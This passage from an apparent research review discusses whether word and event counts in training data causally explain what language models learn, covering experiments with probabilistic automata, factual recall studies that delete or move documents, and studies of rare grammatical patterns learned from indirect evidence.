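Fixing the length would still not produce corpora that differ only in the number of a's, because each additional "a" would replace a "b". If all 500 strings have four symbols, a corpus with 100 a's has 1,900 b's, and a corpus with 750 a's has 1,250. If the event is instead leaving the machine's only state, every symbol is an event, so the count equals the length and no sampler can vary one without the other.

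## What changes when the count is set: three experiments

A researcher who can set the number of occurrences still has to measure how well the model handles the target event. The model's overall score is an average in which rare events carry little weight, so a model can score well and still handle one of them badly. If she uses that score, she assumes that a model that does well overall also handles rare events well.

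With an automaton, we can calculate exactly how much weight each state carries. At every position in a string, the model's probabilities for the next symbol diverge from the automaton's by some amount. The KL divergence between model and automaton is the sum of these amounts over a string, averaged over all strings the automaton can write. If the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each beginning of a string leads to exactly one state, we can sort the positions by state:

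total divergence = the sum, over all states, of (expected visits per string × local divergence).

The local divergence of a state is the average divergence over all visits to it. *The Entropy of Conditional Markov Trajectories* (2012) proves a formula of the same form, in which the entropy of a random path is the sum over states of expected visits times local entropy.

The machine with states EVEN and ODD can stop only in ODD, with probability 0.2, so it visits ODD five times per string on average. It visits EVEN six times on average. If a model matches the machine exactly in ODD but always assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in EVEN instead of the correct 0.5 and 0.5, its local divergence in EVEN is about 0.51 and its total divergence is 6 × 0.51, or about 3.1.

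A larger machine might visit one state 10 times per string and another only 0.01 times, or once in a hundred strings. If the local divergence is 0.001 at the common state and 0.5 at the rare one, the common state adds 0.01 to the total, twice the 0.005 that the rare state adds. This is so even though the model is nearly perfect at the common state and about as bad at the rare one as the model that gave 0.9 and 0.1. Correcting the rare state completely would lower the total by 0.005, the same as halving the negligible error at the common state.

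Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, found something similar in English when they asked quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits so that they fit on ordinary computers, to define 429 rare words and use them in sentences. Strong quantization raised the perplexity (a measure of overall prediction error) of two models by nearly the same amount, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of its correct definitions and the second lost 43.6%. The damage can also be hard to notice in the text a model writes. One small model had correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song, but after quantization it responded that the word was not recognised in English. It still used the word in every sentence that required it, including one about taking "a dirge through Europe".

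### Which part of the score to use

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues therefore measure each model only on the event whose count they set. They need the local divergence before it is multiplied by the number of visits, because the multiplication itself would create a correlation with the count. Suppose a model's local divergence at some state is 0.5 for two automata. One automaton visits the state 0.02 times per string and the other visits it twice, so corpora of 500 strings contain about 10 visits and 1,000 visits. The products are 0.01 and 1. The error would appear to grow a hundredfold with the count, although the model is equally inaccurate at that state in both cases.

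The researchers split the divergence by symbol and by transition in the same way. These scores are harder to interpret than a state's local divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the model is exactly right. A symbol's score is the average logarithm of the ratio of the automaton's probability for that symbol to the model's, so it is negative when the model gives the symbol too much probability. In the EVEN example, "a" scores ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, and "b" scores ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. A falling score usually means a better fit, but it could also mean that the model has begun to overpredict the symbol.

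Even a local divergence averages over easy and hard visits. A transformer may recognise ODD after one b but fail after seven, and the automaton's probabilities determine how often each case arises. The researchers measure the fit against the automaton's ordinary strings, so the mix of cases within one automaton stays the same whatever count they set for training. The mix varies between automata, so the choice of automaton also affects the score in this way.

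### PARITY with 200 sets of probabilities

The first experiment used the automaton with two branches, one for strings of a's and one for PARITY strings. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues kept its states and transitions and drew 200 sets of probabilities, or weightings, at random. They fixed only the stopping probability, at 0.1 in each of the two states where a string can end.

For the observational arm, they sampled an ordinary corpus of 500 strings from each weighting and recorded how often the target state occurred. For the interventional arm, they used 80 of the weightings and set the count with their sampler. Fewer were enough because they could generate corpora with many different counts from one weighting, while an ordinary draw gives only one count. They repeated the comparison with each state as the target. On every corpus, they trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs (long short-term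 memory networks, a type of recurrent network) and kept the run of each type with the lowest total divergence.

The observational and interventional curves differed whether the researchers set the total count or the number of strings containing the event. The experiment also reproduced the known advantage of recurrent networks on PARITY and related it to the amount of data. As visits to ODD increased, the transformer's local divergence there levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. A comparison at one low count would have made the two architectures look more alike.

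The training signal may have favoured the LSTM, so we can't conclude that more PARITY examples would never help the transformer much. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest training set from which each architecture could learn to add a sequence of numbers modulo m. With m = 2, this task is PARITY. When the training examples gave only the final answer, recurrent networks needed far fewer examples than transformers, which failed on all but the smallest tasks. The recurrent networks learned most efficiently when the examples gave the running total next to each number.

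Transformers needed fewer examples when they saw the whole sequence first and then produced the running totals one by one. With m = 5 and sequences of up to 20 numbers, they needed about 1,700 examples in this format and about 2 million when the totals were next to the numbers. The recurrent networks struggled when the whole sequence came first, probably because they had to recall it from a memory of fixed size.

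The training format in the PARITY experiment resembles the one that suits recurrent networks. At each position, the model receives the automaton's probabilities for the next symbol. These probabilities reveal the current state, because the PARITY branch can stop in ODD but never in EVEN. The tenfold gap may therefore be partly due to the training format.

The transformers may also have needed more training steps. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), researchers trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron, a simpler type of network, to judge whether a chosen group of bits contained an odd number of ones. With 10,000 training iterations, the perceptron learned larger groups when it had ten times as many distinct examples, but the transformer did best on the smaller dataset because more varied data slowed its training. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues stopped training after ten checkpoints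 without improvement, so they could have stopped just before a transformer learned the task.

Longer strings may also explain the levelling off. Setting more visits to ODD lengthens the strings, and Hahn and Rofin found that PARITY is harder for transformers to learn on longer strings.

The curves show only the best of ten runs, so they describe what an architecture can achieve with several attempts. This is a fair way to compare architectures, but it overstates how well a typical run does. For example, if a transformer has a one in ten chance of learning PARITY on each run, the best of ten runs will have learned it about 65% of the time. The researchers also chose the best run by its total divergence. When the weighting makes the PARITY branch rare, that total mostly reflects how well the model fits strings of a's, so the run they kept may not have been the best one on PARITY.

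### Random automata and the reversal

For the second experiment, the researchers generated 952 automata with 50 states and 10 symbols. They gave each state a transition for each symbol with probability 0.5, leading to a random state. Strings could end in each state with probability 0.3, and in the states where they could, the automaton stopped with probability 0.3. The researchers intervened on 97 of these automata, with ten weightings each, and trained one LSTM and one transformer per corpus. The event they controlled was writing a chosen symbol in some comparisons and leaving a chosen state in others. The corpora had 500 strings when they set the event's total count and 2,000 when they set the number of strings containing it.

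The interventional and observational curves differed for both types of event, and for symbols they ran in opposite directions at low counts. When the researchers set the count, the error on the chosen symbol fell as the count rose, but in the ordinary corpora the error rose until about 250 occurrences and then began to fall. Someone with only the ordinary corpora would have concluded that, up to about 250, more examples of a symbol make a model worse at predicting it.

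Snæbjarnarson and colleagues attribute the rise to the automata that produce low counts. Ordinary sampling rarely produces so few occurrences, and the automata that do are easier to learn. The paper does not explain why, but a rough calculation suggests one possibility. If strings visited all the states equally often, the chance of stopping at each step would be about 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Strings would then average about ten symbols, and each of the ten symbols in the alphabet would occur about 500 times in a corpus of 500 strings.

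An automaton gets a much lower count only if it generates the chosen symbol unusually rarely or generates unusually short strings. If strings can end in every state that an automaton commonly visits, they average 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 symbols, and each symbol occurs about 117 times. A model of this automaton mostly has to learn the few states near the start. At higher counts, more of the automata generate long strings that pass through dozens of states, so the average error can rise with the count, as it did in the invented example with easy and hard automata.

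This explanation agrees with Borenstein and colleagues' finding about string length, although their scoring method may account for part of that result. A direct test would compare the automata in the low-count range with the others on string length and the number of states they usually visit.

Having 952 automata in one arm and 97 in the other affects the height of the interventional curve more than its direction. If the 97 were easier than average, their whole curve would be too low. But as long as every count includes corpora from each of them, the mixture of automata stays the same along the curve and cannot make it fall. The vertical distance between the two curves is less reliable. The researchers could have made it more reliable by also plotting the ordinary corpora of the same 97 automata.

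The rising part of the observational curve depends on the low counts, which few automata produced. The published bands show only one standard error. For the interventional curve, the bands are calculated as if each run were a separate observation, although ten weightings share each arrangement of states. If weightings of the same arrangement behaved identically, the 970 weightings would provide only as much information as 97, and the true standard error would be about three times as large.

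### One automaton, state by state

The first experiment uses an automaton that the researchers designed to have an easy branch and a hard one, and the second mixes very different automata. A critic could object to either choice, so for the third experiment they drew a single random automaton with 40 states and 10 symbols and changed only its probabilities. They used 400 sets of probabilities for the observational arm and ten for the interventional arm, where they set how many of the 2,000 strings in a corpus visited a given state. They trained five LSTMs and five transformers on each corpus and plotted the results for eight randomly chosen states.

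At low counts, the gap between the curves approached or exceeded a factor of ten at three of the eight states, while a few states showed little or no gap. At one of the three, setting higher counts sharply reduced the error for both architectures, but the observational curve stayed roughly flat or rose. A researcher relying on the ordinary corpora would have missed a large benefit from additional examples. At another state, the two curves ran nearly parallel on a logarithmic error scale, which means that the error fell by about the same proportion in both. The observational curve there gave the wrong size for the error but about the right estimate of how much more data would help.

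How hard a state was also depended on the architecture. The hardest state for the transformer was not the one where the LSTM's final error was highest. Two states of the same automaton can also differ greatly in difficulty at the same count, so one number of examples is unlikely to describe what a whole automaton requires, although the soft limit of 400 per transition proposed by Valvoda and colleagues might suggest that it could.

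Snæbjarnarson and colleagues conclude that confounding is not an artifact of their hand-designed automaton and that it arises at the level of individual states. Changing the probabilities was enough to produce it. However, ten weightings are a small sample for estimating gaps of this size. In an invented example, one weighting in ten gives an error of 1 at some state and the others give 0.01, whatever the count. The true mean is about 0.11, but a random sample of ten weightings has about a 35% chance of including none with the large error, which makes its mean 0.01. If the other arm's mean were close to the true one, the researcher would see an elevenfold gap between the arms even though there was no confounding.

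This kind of chance variation would raise or lower the whole interventional curve, so it is a less convincing explanation for the states where one curve falls steeply and the other stays flat. It could still account for part of the gap at any one state. The eight states also share the same ten weightings, so their gaps are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

### Small models and raw correlations

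The observational arms of all three experiments plotted error against count without adjusting for anything else. Because the researchers knew every automaton completely, they could have calculated its expected string length, entropy and rank, as Borenstein and colleagues did, and compared corpora from automata that were similar in these respects. If that had removed most of the reversal, the lesson would have been to adjust for string length, whereas a reversal that persisted would have made the case for intervention much stronger. The experiments show that a raw correlation can point in the wrong direction, but not how well a careful observational analysis would have done.

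The reversed trend illustrates what could go wrong if someone used ordinary corpora from such automata to estimate how many examples a model needs to learn a symbol. It doesn't overturn any result of Borenstein and colleagues, who did not use occurrence counts.

The models had about 128,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) each. OLMo-7B, the model in the observational part of *What Improves During Pretraining?*, has more than 50,000 times as many. The researchers trained each architecture at only one size and used the same learning rate for both. This could put the transformers at a disadvantage, since Borenstein and colleagues note that transformers need careful tuning for each language. A larger or better-tuned model might need fewer examples, and the gap between the observational and interventional curves might grow or shrink. But the reason for expecting some gap applies at any model size,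 because it requires only that automata differ both in difficulty and in how often they produce the event.

The counts do not carry over to ordinary language models, which learn from text and not from the true next-symbol probabilities. To estimate a probability of 0.3 from observed symbols with a standard error of 0.03, a model would need about 230 visits to the state, while one visit gives the exact figure in these experiments. The peak near 250 occurrences is therefore specific to these automata, this corpus size and this training method, and does not establish a minimum number of examples for learning a symbol.

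Snæbjarnarson and colleagues call standard correlational practice "inherently flawed", but write that they are not presenting a thorough study of any architecture or automaton. Their summary for lay readers adds that correlational studies can reach wrong conclusions about artificial languages and "likely for real language too". The experiments contain no natural language, so the claim about real language is an extrapolation. It is reasonable to the extent that English texts also differ both in which events they contain and in how hard they are to predict, but the experiments give no estimate of how often a correlation in English would mislead, or by how much.

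The paper appeared in June 2026, and no one seems to have published a reply or an independent replication by early December. The researchers have released their code, and a replication could usefully start with the question about adjustment, by calculating each automaton's properties exactly and comparing the adjusted trend with the interventional one.

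## The assumption that word counts explain which facts a model knows

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues had to extrapolate from automata to real language. For factual knowledge in English, researchers have both observational and experimental evidence. Many have correlated word counts with correct answers, and a few have changed the training text and retrained the model.

The correlation appears even in arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, and counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the model's training corpus. With two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. Part of this gap may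 reflect difficulty, since round numbers like 10 and 20 are both common and easy to multiply by.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reported that recall improves with both the size of the model and the frequency of the topic.

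Frequency also correlates with how models represent facts internally. A model represents "Miles Davis" as a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as the instrument a musician plays, multiplying this list by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector closely approximates how the model gets from almost any musician to the right instrument. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, scored each relation by how often they could use this map to change the model's answer, for example from trumpet to guitar. The score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject (here, the musician) and object (the instrument) occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's count and 0.59 for the object's.

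The average score passed 0.9 at about 1,100 joint occurrences in GPT-J, 2,000 in OLMo-7B and 4,400 in OLMo-1B, whether a relation reached that count early or late in training. These counts are averages over whole relations, not thresholds for individual facts. A model can also answer well at much lower counts. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average.

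### What else changes with the count

A fact found in 10,000 documents usually differs from one found in ten in more than frequency. For instance, it tends to appear in more wordings. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a model could answer questions about a fact only if it had seen the fact in several sentence templates during pretraining. If so, a sentence copied 10,000 times may teach less than a hundred documents that each phrase the fact differently. The timing of exposures can matter too, and a total count doesn't show it. The same review describes an experiment with invented facts in which each exposure raised a fact's probability slightly, and the gain then faded unless the fact came up again.

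Famous people and places also have more names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about the same facts under different names. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when they used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Accuracy rose with the frequency of the name used, and often also with the total frequency of the person or thing under all its names. A researcher who counts only one name therefore misses some of the text the model learned from.

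Well-known entities also appear in many documents about other matters. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy correlates with how often the question's entity occurs, and with how often the answer's does, whether or not the two occur together. But both correlations disappeared among questions whose two entities occurred together in fewer than five documents. Common entities tend to occur alongside more other entities, so their individual counts correlate with accuracy overall. *MemoReason* (2026) found no clear relationship in a related test, which compared how well OLMo-3-7B-Think answered questions about documents with real names and with invented ones. The advantage of real names had a correlation of −0.10 with how often those names occurred in training, with a confidence interval that included zero. One reason may be that the count was an average over individual names, not over the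 pairs that make up a fact.

Some answers are also easy to guess. A model trained on no text about a particular film will often be right in answering that its original language is English. Merullo and colleagues dropped a relation between landmarks and continents from their analysis because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. If common answers are more often correct, their counts will correlate with accuracy even when the model has learned nothing about the subjects.

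Finally, questions about rare facts might be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with human answers and found the opposite trend, with people most accurate on the questions that had the fewest relevant documents. However, those people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. Their accuracy shows that the rare questions were easy to answer from a page, but not whether the facts were easy to remember.

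Whether a model gives the right answer also depends on the form of the question, even when the number of times it has seen the fact is fixed. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the same 1,000 invented capitals, always in sentences like "The capital of X is Y." Beforehand, one copy had seen other capitals only in that form, and the other had seen them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both copies completed the original sentence almost perfectly. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the first copy got 0% right and the second 97.7%, although neither had seen that form in training. The first copy stayed at 0% even when it was trained on the new facts for four times as long.

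A researcher who saw only the list test might wrongly conclude that the first copy needed more examples of each capital. The ability to answer in new forms carried over from other facts, so a model trained on varied web text may already have it for common kinds of question. But a low score on a rare fact can still mean that the model learned the fact and fails to produce it when asked in that way.

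Comparing models trained on different corpora could hold the fact and the question constant, since one corpus might mention Dante's birthplace often and another rarely. But the corpora are too alike, because facts that are rare in one are mostly rare in the others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked quiz questions by their number of relevant documents in five well-known corpora, and the rank correlations between corpora were between 0.87 and 0.97.

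### Adjusting for what the researchers measured

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate a causal effect without retraining a model. They suspected that models often answer with the object that occurs most often with the subject, regardless of the question. For example, BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, completed "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France".

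They began with a causal graph. In simplified form, the part that concerns this suspicion is:

- subject, relation and object → facts about the world
- facts about the world → how often a subject and an object occur together, and which object is the subject's most frequent partner
- facts, joint counts and sentence patterns → sentences → dataset → model
- model and prompt → prediction

The supposed cause, X, is whether an object is the subject's most frequent partner. The outcome, Y, is whether the model predicts that object. The joint count is a confounder, because a most frequent partner usually has a high count, and a high count can affect the model in other ways. If the graph is right, adjusting for a suitable set of measured variables Z is enough:

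P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z.

For this effect, Z is the joint count, which the researchers sorted into five ranges, from 0–1 to more than 1,000. Each range's weight is its share of all cases, as in the comparison of words within categories.

In an invented example with two count ranges, a fifth of the cases have high counts and the rest have low counts. At high counts, the model predicts an object 60% of the time if it is the most frequent partner and 40% if it is the runner-up. At low counts, the rates are 10% and 6%. The adjusted rates are 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 6% = 12.8%, so the effect is 7.2 points. If 35% of the most frequent partners have high counts but only 5% of the runners-up do, the raw rates are 27.5% and 7.7%. Most of this 19.8-point difference comes from the counts.

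Elazar and colleagues also matched the most frequent partner for each subject and prompt with the next most frequent one. They included prompts to which the true fact was probably the wrong answer, such as the one about Paris. The estimated effect was 18.5 points for the base version of BERT, 19.8 for the large version, and between 14 and 17 for four versions of a related model, ALBERT. Untrained networks with random weights scored close to zero. Across 25 BERT models, the average effect ranged from almost nothing for people's occupations to nearly 58 points for manufacturers and capitals.

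They also trained RoBERTa, another type of model, on the same text as BERT, and the effect in RoBERTa was only 5.8 points. The word counts were identical, so their effect also depends on how developers build and train the model.

These estimates assume that the researchers have measured every variable that affects both X and Y. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption, known as exchangeability within groups of equal Z, strong and untestable. It could easily fail here, because Paris occurs most often with France largely because it is the capital, and a model that had properly learned that fact but overlooked the word "not" would also answer "France". The ranges are also wide. Paris occurs with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042, but both counts fall in the top range, so adjusting for the range does not remove this tenfold difference.

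Even if the assumption holds, the estimate concerns an object's rank among the subject's partners. It doesn't measure how much a model would gain from another hundred documents about a fact, which the correlation between counts and accuracy seems to show.

### Taking documents away

Kandpal and colleagues tested the effect of relevant documents directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They then picked 100 quiz questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both the question's entity and the answer's, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that had few, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly.

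The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. To account for this, the researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. That does not correct for the shorter training, which could have lowered accuracy on those questions too. Comparing the models on questions with similar counts whose documents were not deleted would have shown how much of the loss came from shorter training. That share was probably small, since the second model was only slightly worse overall.

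The documents also matched the facts only roughly. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some relevant information, and the rest only mentioned both names.

*Rewriting History* reports a more targeted test, which replaced documents instead of deleting them. The researchers used two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its checkpoints and the exact order of its training data. For each size, they chose facts that the model first got right at a certain checkpoint and kept getting right until a much later one. They then went back to the checkpoint before the first correct one and repeated the training between the two. In that stretch, they replaced the documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length. They ran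 each condition five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

This replaced between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell in every case, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer for the relation. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object suppressed the learning completely, but this required replacing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents.

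*Rewriting History* also gives results for all the other facts in the test, which served as controls. The model's accuracy on these hardly changed, so the replacements did not simply make it worse at answering questions. The control is less convincing for the larger replacement, because the model had known many of the control facts for longer or did not know them at all, and a newly learned fact may be easier to disturb than either. Newly learned facts about other entities would have made a better comparison.

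Several things could explain the accuracy that remained after the smaller replacement. The model had already trained for 1,500 to 3,000 steps, and the researchers changed only the next 500 or 150. So 75% to 95% of its training up to the test was unchanged, including any earlier documents that mentioned both entities. Those documents may have brought the model close to learning the fact. The search also looked for exact strings, so it could have missed documents that used another name. And a model might combine documents, learning from one that a town is in Bavaria and from another that Bavaria is in Germany.

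Documents about one entity may help only when the model also has some information linking that entity to the other. If so, the result of the larger replacement is compatible with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that single-entity counts stop predicting accuracy when the pair is rare. For example, a thousand pages about Dante that never mention Florence cannot by themselves teach a model where he was born, but they may help it use the few pages that do mention Florence.

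The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They took facts that the model had learned one checkpoint later and moved the documents that mentioned both entities from that later stretch of training to the earlier one. Accuracy on these facts rose above its original level in every case but did not reach 100%, although the original model had learned all of them by the next checkpoint. Accuracy on the control items again hardly changed.

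### Questions without two names to search for

Many questions do not link two named entities. One in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, asks what herpetologists study. For MMLU and for OpenBookQA and SciQ, two sets of science questions, the researchers behind *Rewriting History* searched for relevant documents in two ways. One method, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the question and its correct answer. The other, DPR, uses a neural network to compare their meanings. The researchers replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question and trained again, with these results:

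| Accuracy on newly learned questions (%) | MMLU | OpenBookQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, original documents | 89.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B, BM25 matches replaced | 76.0 | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPR matches replaced | 86.0 | 78.0 | 59.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B, original documents | 84.8 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B, BM25 matches replaced | 46.8 | 65.3 | 50.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPR matches replaced | 57.1 | 70.0 | 55.0 |
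| Majority baseline | 26.9 | 27.6 | 25.0 |

Accuracy fell in every case but stayed well above the baseline. The researchers had another model, GPT-5, judge whether samples of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question. Between 9.8% and 61.3% did, depending on the dataset and the search method. BM25 found more relevant documents than DPR, and replacing its matches also lowered accuracy more. This suggests that the documents' content matters, not just the disruption of replacing them.

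Moving relevant documents to an earlier point in training gave less consistent results. With BM25, the larger model's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 53.7% on MMLU and from 11.9% to 59.4% on SciQ. The smaller model's rose only from 21.3% to 29.1% on MMLU and from 15.2% to 22.7% on OpenBookQA. The researchers had chosen questions that the model was getting wrong, so its accuracy started below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Any change that merely shuffled its answers would have raised the score towards that level. The smaller model's gains on those two tests are therefore weak evidence of learning, but the larger model's gains on MMLU and SciQ are too large for this explanation.

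### A real cause that explains little about a single fact

The correlation correctly indicated the direction of the effect. Documents that mention both the subject and the object help a model learn the fact, since removing them lowers accuracy and adding them raises it. These results show no sign of the reversal that Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found with automata.

The count is misleading if it is treated as the whole explanation or used to predict whether a model knows a particular fact. Suppose that half the questions in a test have ten relevant documents each and the other half have 10,000, and that BLOOM answers 25% of the first half and 55% of the second correctly. The average difference is large, but the count explains only about 9% of the variation in whether the model gets a question right, because the model still gets many rare facts right and many common ones wrong. Merullo and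 colleagues' correlation of 0.82 is so high partly because they averaged over all the facts in each relation, which hides the differences between individual facts.

*What Improves During Pretraining?* (October 2026) examined individual questions and found that even the strongest predictor, answer frequency, explained only about 2% of the remaining variation. Perhaps surprisingly, the model's preference for the correct answer grew more for rarer answers. This is probably because the study measured the change between 83 billion and 2,457 billion training tokens. The model may already have learned many of the common answers by the start of that period, leaving less to gain. The study also counted only exact matches, so it missed facts expressed in other words.

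The retraining tests do not establish the shape of the relationship between a fact's document count and how well a model knows it. Kandpal and colleagues compared a fact's natural count with a count of nearly zero, and *Rewriting History* changed the documents in one short stretch of training. Neither test shows whether cutting a fact from 10,000 documents to ten would make it as hard for the model as facts that naturally have ten. *Predictable Confabulations* acknowledges that its observational design cannot settle the causal role of frequency, and calls for pretraining experiments that vary a concept's frequency independently of the model's capacity.

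## The assumption that a rare sentence pattern is learned from its own examples

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with singular nouns. If a language model gives this rare pattern a higher probability than the ungrammatical "a five beautiful days", a researcher might conclude that the model learned it from the few examples in the training corpus. If the ungrammatical version gets the higher probability, she might conclude that the corpus had too few examples, or that the pattern is too hard for this kind of model.

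Both conclusions assume that a model learns a pattern only from sentences that contain it. Linguists call these sentences direct evidence. A corpus also contains indirect evidence, which is sentences that lack the pattern but still provide information about it. For instance, "a few days" shows that "a" can come before a plural noun, and "five miles is a long way" shows that a plural measurement can take a singular verb. A model could have learned the rare pattern from sentences like these, or failed to learn it because its corpus had too few of them.

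As with documents about facts, researchers can test the assumption by removing or altering every instance of the pattern and retraining. If the retrained model still handles the pattern, the remaining sentences were enough to learn it from. The direct examples may still have affected the original model, since either they or the other sentences might be enough on their own.

### Changing how often verbs appear

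An early experiment of this kind changed the frequency of words instead of removing a pattern. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained BERT on Wikipedia and tested whether it made verbs agree with their subjects ("the section adds nothing", not "the section add nothing"). The test sentences were grammatical but meaningless, so only the subject indicated the correct verb form. BERT chose the wrong form 15.6% of the time if the subject and verb had appeared together in a training sentence, and 17.6% if they had not. A model that had only memorised pairs would have got half of the unseen pairs wrong, so BERT had learned something close to a general rule.

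The frequency of the verb forms mattered much more. The error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the competing one, and 62.5% when the competing form was at least 16 times as common. But a form that is more common than its competitor also tends to be common in absolute terms, so the ordinary corpus could not show whether relative or absolute frequency mattered.

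The researchers therefore chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them, and added sentences back at controlled frequencies. The results showed that both correlations reflected real effects. When the singular and plural forms were kept equally common, errors fell steadily as the number of examples of each rose from one to 10,000. When one form's frequency was held constant and the other's was raised, errors on the first form increased.

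They also trained small classifiers to tell from BERT's internal representation of a verb whether it was singular or plural. The classifiers often failed on rare verbs, which suggests that BERT had not yet learned which form those verbs were. Learning this took between 10 and 100 examples. When the competing form was far more common, the classifiers still succeeded, but BERT predicted the common form. A wrong answer on a rare verb is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the rule.

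In 2024, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues extended the method to whole sentence patterns and called it filtered-corpus training. For example, researchers can remove every sentence whose subject has a prepositional phrase attached, train a new model on the rest, and then test it on sentences of the kind they removed. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes the effect of this filtering on the models' grammatical judgements as "quite low". This result established that indirect evidence can be enough for many patterns, but it did not identify which sentences provide that evidence.

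### Learning "a beautiful five days" without seeing it

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) searched for examples of the pattern in "a beautiful five days". They used BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words intended to match the amount of language a person might encounter while growing up. They found 2,448 instances in 11.5 million utterances, or about 0.02%.

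They tested the models on 2,027 new instances that people had rated as clearly acceptable. Each came with four corrupted versions. One swapped the adjective and numeral, and the other three left out the article, the adjective or the numeral. A model got an item right only if it scored the correct version above all four. To calculate the score, they divided the model's probability for the phrase by the probability expected from its word frequencies alone, took the logarithm, and divided the result by the phrase's length. This prevents a version from scoring higher just because its words are common.

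Models trained on the intact corpus got about 70% right, and models trained without the pattern got 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. They aren't independent, because all four involve the same correct version. If the five scores were random, the correct version would rank first 20% of the time. The 47% is well above both figures. Simple models that track only sequences of two or four words got nothing right.

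Removing the 2,448 examples, only 0.02% of the utterances, lowered the score by 23 percentage points, so the examples mattered, but they don't account for the whole 70%.

In another version of the corpus, the researchers kept the words of each instance but put them in an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus got 37% right when tested on the ungrammatical order, which they had seen about 2,400 times, and 43% on the correct order, which they had never seen. The two tests use different corrupted versions, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, based on the number of examples, one would have expected the models to do much better on the ungrammatical order.

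The number of examples also left out how varied they were. Misra and Mahowald split the original instances into two halves of 1,224, one with a wide range of adjectives, numerals and nouns and the other with a narrow range. Models trained on the varied half generally gave new instances higher scores. (Variety in the numerals alone made little difference.)

### Which commoner sentences mattered

The researchers then removed related patterns as well, repeating other text to keep the corpus the same size:

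| Related pattern | Utterances affected |
|---|---|
| "the beautiful five days" | 15,781 |
| "a few days", "a couple bottles" | 55,373 |
| The above row, plus measurements treated as singular ("six months is a long time") | 62,744 |
| Adjectives following "a" or "an" more often than numerals do | 571,874 |

Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look most like the target. The other three changes lowered the scores substantially. The last change removed enough text to make adjectives and numerals equally common after "a" or "an", where adjectives are normally about 15 times as common. Removing the same amount of text at random lowered the scores much less. Removing the related patterns also had a smaller effect when the corpus still contained "a beautiful five days", as we would expect if the two kinds of evidence can partly replace each other.

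This approach can only test related patterns that someone has thought of. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, instead searched for them with influence functions, which estimate how a model's preferences would change if a training sentence counted for slightly more or less. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they trained new models without the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the corpus. This lowered accuracy on the pattern by 3.2 to 44.4 points more (median about 12) than removing random sentences of the same length with similarly common words. When they removed the sentences selected for a different pattern, the loss was typically only 0.3 points, so the influential sentences were not just generally useful.

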